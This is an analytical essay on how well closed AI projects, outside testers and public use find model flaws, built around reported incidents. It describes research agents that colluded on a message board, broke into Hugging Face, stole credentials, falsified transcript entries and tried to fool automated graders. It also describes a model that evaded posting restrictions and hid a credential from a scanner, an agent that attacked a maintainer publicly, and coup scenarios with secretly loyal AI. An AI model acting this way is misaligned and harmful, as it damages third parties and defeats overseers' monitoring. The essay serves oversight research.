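| Mythos 5's attack on a software project | AISI, in a hacking test | 43 runs over a few days | AISI's security staff, with filters off and full logs | A similar attack in its own tests, disclosed two days after AISI's alert | Runs stopped, replays, tighter controls |
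| Mythos 5's malicious package | Anthropic, in a hacking test | One run, then probably a month or more unread | Anthropic, with full records | Milder forms in earlier models | Disclosure, new tests and monitors |
| Mythos Preview's recklessness | Anthropic's staff at work | Internal use after a 24-hour review | Anthropic, through monitoring | The review had not revealed the worst of it | Less severe behaviour in the final version |

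Only one of the six discoveries depended on public use, and even there some staff had sensed the problem first. This is only weak evidence against the value of scale, because none of these flaws was rare in the setting where people found it. Mythos 5, for example, misbehaved in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or about one in five. The argument for scale concerns flaws that appear once in a million interactions. The six cases provide almost no evidence about those, because nobody can write a detailed account of a flaw that only two users saw, in separate conversations, and both dismissed.

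Expertise and access explain these findings at least as much as independence does. Apollo, Transluce and AISI all had skilled staff, access to models that the public couldn't use, and time set aside to look for problems. A team of Anthropic employees with the same skills, time and instructions might have found the same things. The clearest evidence for the value of independence would be a flaw that insiders had seen and dismissed, and that outsiders then recognised using the same material. GPT-4o comes closest, but the outsiders who recognised the problem were millions of users, so the case can't separate the effect of independence from that of scale.

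### Why published cases mislead

Evaluation groups have an incentive to publish the flaws they find, because a striking discovery brings them attention and funding. A developer that finds a flaw midway through training usually fixes it without publishing the finding.

In an invented example, a developer finds 90 flaws in a model and publishes 5 of them, while outsiders find 10 and publish 8. Outsiders found 10% of the flaws but account for 8 of the 13 published cases, or 62%. In general,

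published odds = true odds × (share that outsiders publish / share that developers publish)

Here, outsiders found 10 of every 100 flaws and the developer found the other 90. Outsiders publish 80% of the flaws they find, while the developer publishes about 5.6%, so the ratio of outsider finds to developer finds is 8 to 5 among published flaws, 14.4 times the ratio among all flaws. That multiplier can't be calculated from the published cases alone, because they leave out the flaws that were fixed silently.

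Some pressures have the opposite effect. Outside testers often work under agreements that let the developer withhold their findings, as Anthropic could have done with METR's October review. Users who notice a flaw usually don't report it. Developers also publish some of their own discoveries, even embarrassing ones. Anthropic (2026), for example, published the results of its search for serious misbehaviour by agents in simulations, which covered its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and two Chinese companies.

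Outside tests that find nothing attract less notice, but they should be included in any estimate of how productive outside testing is. UK AISI tested whether Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would spontaneously sabotage safety research and reported that neither did. It cautioned that the models might have recognised the test and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. A count of successful outside discoveries leaves out results like this one.

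Cases also arrive in clusters. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Google all reported incidents in the following two months. Once one organisation had announced such a failure, the others had a strong reason to search their records for something similar. The five announcements are therefore much weaker evidence of who is best at finding flaws than five unprompted discoveries would be, because they reflect where people had just started looking more than how well they looked.

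The record of known flaws also depends on who gets access to the models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and it had paused some external hacking tests after the July incidents. An outside team can't find flaws in a model it never receives, however independent it is. If a developer withdraws access after an embarrassing discovery, outsiders will find fewer flaws even if the models are no better.

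Developers usually test first, so outsiders tend to find flaws that the developer has missed. This selection makes outsiders look more perceptive than they are, since nobody counts the easy flaws they would also have found. It is less of a problem for someone deciding whether to pay for outside scrutiny, who wants to know how many flaws remain after the developer's staff have finished and how many of those an outsider would catch. Apollo's work on Opus 4 is weak evidence on that point because Anthropic had already seen much of what Apollo reported.

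People with no access to a model's internals or test results can also discover its flaws through the damage it does. Anthropic recounts an incident in which a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind. He could see that something had gone wrong without the model's logs or training as an evaluator. He was a bystander who encountered the agent because it had been released. People debating who should test models rarely mention bystanders, but a widely used agent comes into contact with many of them.

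### What a fair comparison would record

A better record would list every flaw found, including those the developer fixed before release, with the date each first appeared in any log and the date someone recognised it. In the January break-in, those dates were about seven months apart. A record with only the second date would wrongly suggest that the flaw was hard to trigger rather than hard to notice.

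A fair comparison of the groups that find flaws would also have to measure effort, because a group's count of flaws means little without the number of interactions it had, the hours its people spent and the access they were given. It would have to include false alarms as well. The auditors in the sandbagging exercise at first accused every honest model, and a list of true discoveries alone would have hidden that.

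Records of past cases can't fully separate independence, scale and access, because the three tend to occur together, but an experiment could. A developer would give an unreleased model to several equally skilled teams, some of its own staff and some of outsiders. Half the teams of each kind would have only a chat window, and half would have the model's reasoning and internal logs. All teams would have the same number of hours and would submit sealed findings before seeing anyone else's. If outsiders found more than staff with the same access, independence would be the likely reason. The developer would then release the model and count the new flaws users reported in the first three months to measure what scale had added.

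The overlap between teams would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws everybody had missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If staff find n₁ flaws, outsiders find n₂, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose staff find 40 flaws, outsiders find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 80 (40 × 20 ÷ 10). The two groups have found 50 of these, so about 30 remain. The formula assumes that the groups' searches are unrelated. If the groups share assumptions, they will find the same easy flaws, the overlap will be too high, and more than 30 flaws will remain.

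Companies have begun to publish some of the information needed to compare how insiders and outsiders find flaws. Järviniemi and colleagues cite nine misalignment reports that OpenAI had released by September 2026, and Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. Whether such reports can be used for this comparison will depend on whether the criteria cover flaws that a company fixed quietly, and whether the reports give the number of interactions it took to find each flaw.

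## What a closed project with large internal use would lose

A closed project has no users to complain about its models and no outside teams to compare with its own. Its staff have to trigger, recognise, report and repair every flaw themselves. Internal use would still produce plenty of interactions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one series of hacking tests in July 2026.

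How much the project loses depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose its staff and agents complete 100 million jobs a month (an invented figure), nearly all of them coding or research.

| Flaw | Appearances a month | Share that someone recognises and reports | Reports a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in 1 of every 10,000 jobs | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Bad advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations with a distressed person, with 10 such conversations a month | 0.01 | all | 0.01 |
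| Sabotage in 1 of every 10,000 jobs, which the model hides | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |

The cheating is ordinary misconduct in the project's main line of work. It happens so often that the project can find it without outsiders, even if people overlook 99 cases in 100. The other two flaws each produce about one report every eight years. The bad advice is rare because the project's work hardly ever creates the situation that triggers it, but a public release would create that situation every day. The sabotage happens constantly, but the model conceals it. Public users would have little chance of noticing it either, since they see less of a model's reasoning and actions than its developer does. To find concealed flaws, the project needs outside examiners more than it needs users, because examiners would look in different places and have no reason to keep quiet.

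The project can still find many rare failures. In this example, a flaw in one of every 10 million coding jobs would appear about ten times a month, and it would show up sooner than in a public product that people seldom used for coding. But the project would miss rare failures that arise only when people outside it use the model in their own lives and work.

### Substitutes for public use

A closed project could try to replace the public in several ways at once. The table gives a rough judgement of what each would contribute.

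| Substitute | Trigger | Recognise | Report | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Good for the project's own work, poor elsewhere | Good, but staff share assumptions | Depends on managers | Good when the flaw disrupts work |
| Agents at work | Huge volume, little variety | Poor without monitoring | Poor without monitoring | No help |
| Agents posing as users | Good for situations someone has thought of | As good as the grader | Automatic for listed flaws | No help |
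| Old conversation logs | Good for past uses | As good as the grader | Automatic for listed flaws | No help |
| Blind internal teams | Moderate | Good for the kinds of flaw they practise on | Depends on managers | Little help |
| A few cleared outsiders | Low volume and variety | Good | Good if they can publish | Some pressure to act |

Staff use works best when a flaw gets in the way of the staff's own jobs. In 2026, OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one of the failures OpenAI described, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. Earlier models had given up in this situation, but this one spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on a public website. In another, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access,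 turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole job instead of judging each action separately. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

All four steps took place inside the company. The repair slowed internal work, according to an OpenAI employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, because it meant withdrawing a model the employee called "well loved". But the problem was easy to recognize, because the model openly explained in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner.

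Real work also has an advantage over tests. Joey KL argues in a short post on the forum LessWrong that frontier models have become much better at recognising tests, so developers should also treat gradual deployment, including internal deployment, as evidence about safety. A closed project could gather this evidence, but it would cover only the kinds of work the project does.

Mowshowitz objected that a developer who keeps patching failures is "sitting on a time bomb", because the underlying misalignment remains. If each patch removes only the failures that the monitors catch, the failures left in the model may be ones the monitors miss. Public release does not solve this problem, but it does mean that people who did not design the last patch will encounter the next failure.

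Agents can pose as users as well as do the project's own work. In the invented example, if someone thought to run a million realistic simulated conversations with distressed people, the model would give the bad advice about a thousand times. A grader would still have to recognise the advice as bad.

A project that once had a public product could instead replay its old conversation logs with each new model, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations. But OpenAI learned how accurate its forecasts were, including the badly wrong one for calculator hacking, only by releasing the models and counting how often the predicted behaviors occurred. A closed project could make the same mistake and never discover it, because it would have no new public conversations to check against. Its logs would also become more outdated every month.

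Blind internal teams, which search for flaws that colleagues have planted, can show a project where its methods fail. They do little to get flaws reported and fixed, because the results go to the same managers who want to use the model.

Admitting a few cleared outsiders may be the smallest change that gives a closed project any independent scrutiny. METR's pilot with four companies in early 2026 gives some idea of what such outsiders can do. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but it thought they could not have made one that was very hard to stop.

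A company could withdraw without the public knowing at any time before it approved the release of its private information, and an awkward finding could have led it to do so. METR also admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims, partly to protect its working relationships, though it could not firmly support these claims and they mattered little to its assessment.

### The Hugging Face incident

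In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters against hacking turned off. The incident is therefore a good test of what a closed project might notice by itself.

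The table combines OpenAI's technical report on the incident with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
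| 5 July | After a shared service failed, responders found that someone had taken control of it as an administrator | They repaired the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected a break-in to its servers | It closed the routes the intruder had used and rebuilt the affected machines |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack, without knowing which model was behind it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
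| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies made the connection |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It stopped running and training the main model on 25 July.

Triggering the flaw was easy. About 1,200 agents joined the message board that the attackers used, and later agents joined because earlier ones had left messages for them. This behaviour would not have appeared in a test of one agent at a time, so OpenAI's heavy internal use revealed something a small evaluation could have missed. The heavy use also made the damage worse, because the agents shared tools and stolen credentials.

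The failure came in the later steps. An internal team had seen the main warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in. Responders saw some of them again in June and found a serious compromise in July, but they treated it mainly as a security fault to repair and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication. It now says that such behaviour does not always fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident. Its staff may also have expected strange network activity from agents in a hacking test, whereas outsiders would be less likely to expect it.

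Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the attack. The company had cut the agents off by 13 July, about two days after they first ran their own commands on its servers. This comparison favors the outsider, because a break-in to a working service is more alarming than odd messages in a test environment, and companies watch for attacks on themselves.

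Hugging Face also recognised the attack without identifying the flaw. It suggested that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely available model with no restrictions. It did not mention that a developer might have lost control of agents in its own tests. People can hardly trace damage to a model they don't know exists, so secrecy weakens even the scrutiny that comes from its victims.

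OpenAI might have discovered the connection without Hugging Face's announcement. A separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert on 19 July, and staff found the stolen credentials while investigating it. Hugging Face then confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. But a project determined to stay secret could have found the same credentials and told nobody.

### What outside investigators added

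OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

The investigators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% took part. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but wanted to help their "peers". A closed project therefore can't assume that its agents will be independent witnesses to one another's misconduct. Thousands of copies of a model may generate as much use as thousands of users, but without the complaints those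 users would make.

The outsiders also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI's report describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could deceive it. Many had already worked out the answers but wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had got them. This difference affects the fix, because hiding the solutions would not stop a model that already has the answer and is trying to disguise where it came from.

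The two reports are also hard to reconcile on concealment. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed to falsify the record of an agent's actions had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The outside investigators found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given them, about 7% of the total. Both could be true if those transcripts differed from the logs OpenAI meant. The false entries METR found were all small, obvious experiments, and it warned that it could have missed subtler ones.

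Neither report found much sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. The agents tried to deceive the automatic grader and discussed this openly in their written reasoning, which let both sets of investigators reconstruct what happened. The incident is therefore good evidence of how a company handles misconduct that its models describe openly, but much weaker evidence of whether it would catch a model that hid its intentions from everyone.

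OpenAI first gave the outsiders about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps and asked for more, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), Greenblatt later said that their understanding had "shifted greatly" on the last visit.

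OpenAI still controlled most of the terms. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on its own systems on 19 July. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could not question the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although METR said that no redactions other than those it noted had removed anything important to its conclusions.

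The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which was too much for three people to read. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read them, though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it. The investigators had independent interests, but they relied on a model that probably shared some of the attackers' assumptions.

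Jackson and Ford objected that a company with large financial and institutional incentives had chosen its own investigators and decided what they saw. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that trying not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders again had affected some of its wording and redactions. A closed project might offer even less outside scrutiny, since OpenAI had publicly admitted the incident before it agreed to the investigation.

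### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack. Its filters would have flagged the hacking tasks as unsafe. In experiments after the incident, the standing instructions and software from its products made the models more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the cases OpenAI tried. OpenAI also said its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

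These claims are plausible. Checking them was not METR's task, but it thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But OpenAI ran its experiments after it knew what had gone wrong, and it is easier to show that a safeguard catches a known attack than an unknown one.

Someone also has to act on an alert. OpenAI received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests continued. Under its new rules, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That change may do more than the new monitor to prevent another incident, because it makes pausing the default.

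OpenAI built those safeguards for customers but ran its research models without them. It had monitored the reasoning of coding agents its staff used, but had paid less attention to research tests. A closed project with no customers would have less reason to build such safeguards, and much of its use would resemble the research work in which OpenAI left them off.

The same facts weaken the case that a public release would have exposed the flaw. If the safeguards made the behaviour a hundred times rarer, people would need to run a hundred times as many jobs for the same chance of seeing it. The public could run that many, but the filters would block most of the hacking tasks that triggered it. The flaw was much easier to find in the research setting, where the safeguards were off.

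OpenAI called the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination was not rare in these tests, though it may be in public use. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also reviewed the main model's training and found that attempts to get around technical limits had become more common over time.

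### Proposals for governing internal use

Months before the incident, several groups had proposed ways to examine models that companies use internally. In January 2025, METR compared powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which can harm the public while still in a laboratory. Crash tests before sale make sense for a car because most of the danger falls on people who buy or use it, but thieves could steal an AI model, or employees could misuse it, before its release. METR recommended testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, closer monitoring inside companies, public explanations of how companies manage these risks, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It accepted that secrecy gives some protection against theft.

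Whistleblower protection would be especially valuable in a closed project, where an employee may be the only person who can report a flaw that managers have dismissed. It would not help much with a flaw that no employee recognises.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, expects competition to make companies release less, because a company that keeps its best model to itself can use it to automate research and pull further ahead. The report warns that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, could enter the research process and gather resources undetected, and that a company could accumulate great power without the public noticing.

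The report looks for precedents in industries that handle pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where developers must assess risks and restrict access even during research. It recommends testing for scheming before internal use and limiting which employees can use the most advanced models. It also recommends that each company have a board and a team to oversee internal deployment, share safety information with cleared staff and government agencies, and prepare emergency plans with governments. Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union. They thought the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them.

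A team with this job might have connected what different OpenAI staff saw in May, June and July. OpenAI has since adopted similar measures, and now plans to run alignment tests on models it uses only internally and to define who must respond to misbehaviour and who can stop the activity. But an internal board shares the company's interests and probably many of its assumptions. Disclosure to government agencies would add more independence, if the agencies had the skill to question what they received. Neither an internal board nor disclosure would add much variety to how the models are used.

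In a post from around June 2026, the AI Futures Project said that safety measures aimed at public release could make matters worse. If a misaligned model automates a company's research, it can shape the goals of its successors. Intervention may be too late by the time the company is deciding whether to release a successor capable of taking over the world. Delaying only the release does not reduce the danger from internal use, and outsiders fall further behind. The group tentatively recommends against such delays unless the company also slows development and internal use. It adds that a company would ideally release a model nearly able to automate AI research before using it for research.

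The post concedes that selected safety researchers, policymakers and businesses could provide some of the benefits of a public release, though probably not most. It also treats access by criminals and terrorists as a serious objection. It rates the risk of catastrophic misuse as quite low for models at the level of Mythos, but predicts real trade-offs for later models. It argues that delay would probably reduce misuse in the near term, but that the effect over roughly one to five years is unclear because defenders also learn from access. It tentatively concludes that delay does harm in the longer run, partly because large jumps in public capability would leave society less prepared. It describes faster AI research by rivals as perhaps the biggest drawback of release.

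The Hugging Face incident supports the post's concern about the gap between what companies have and what outsiders can study. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine the model that drove the attack, even after it had harmed another company. But the model was a research prototype, and a company can't publicly release every version it trains. A public release would also have given the model's persistence and hacking ability to anyone who wanted them. When misuse is the main objection to release, cleared outsiders can provide some independent recognition, but without the variety that only a wide public can provide.

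### A group seeking power

The discussion so far has assumed that the closed project wants to find its models' flaws, even if its incentives sometimes get in the way. A group that planned to seize power illegitimately would look for different flaws. The report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes this danger, and Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about it in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP.

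Davidson explained that people who seize power have always needed help from many others. Soldiers and officials have scruples, so a leader has to offer them some justification. Sufficiently capable AI systems could replace these helpers and obey far more readily. The people seizing power might not need to control most of the systems. Davidson thought it could be enough if a tenth were secretly loyal to them and the rest did nothing during a crisis.

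Such a group would want its AI to obey, so it would have good reason to look for disobedience, unreliability and any sign that the model had goals of its own. Its members might care about these flaws more than an ordinary company would, because a failure could put them in prison. But they would not see the model's loyalty to them as a flaw, however dangerous everyone else found it, and they might see its refusal of an illegal order as a flaw to train away.

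Human helpers who might refuse to take part might also notice something wrong with the AI. By replacing them, the group would protect its secret but lose observers whose interests and assumptions differ from its own.

Fear of leaks would also limit testing. Suppose the group believes there is a probability p that its AI has a flaw that would ruin the plan. Another month of testing would find and fix such a flaw with probability d, but there is a probability l that somebody would expose the group during that month. If its members consider exposure as bad as failure, another month of testing is worthwhile only if, roughly,

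p × d > l

If d is 50% and l is 10%, the group stops testing when it thinks the chance of a ruinous flaw has fallen to about 20%. A developer with nothing to hide would have reason to keep testing. Adding testers would raise d, but also l. If the group feared that a rival would act first, it would have more reason not to wait.

The group would have particular trouble with blind audits. One of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench, the earlier experiment with planted flaws, was a secret geopolitical loyalty, so a good audit could reveal exactly what the group wanted to hide. The group would have to keep capable auditors away from the model, or let only its own members do the auditing. It could still test the model with old conversation logs and AI agents posing as users, which cannot leak to a newspaper as a horrified employee can. But AI testers might share the model's blind spots, or even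 cooperate with it as OpenAI's agents cooperated with one another.

The group would probably still find ordinary misconduct, because a model that often disobeyed would do so in daily work. Rare failures would be much harder to find, because the situation the group cared about most, an actual attempt to take power, might occur only once. The group could simulate that situation, but the model might recognise the simulations as tests.

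Deliberate concealment would be even harder to detect. A model pretending to be loyal would pass the same tests as a loyal one, and the group would have few people left who could tell the difference. If the group had trained the model to hide its loyalty from outsiders, it would also have taught the model to deceive its examiners. Davidson's point about a loyal minority could then work against the group, because a tenth of its systems might be enough to betray it if the others did nothing.
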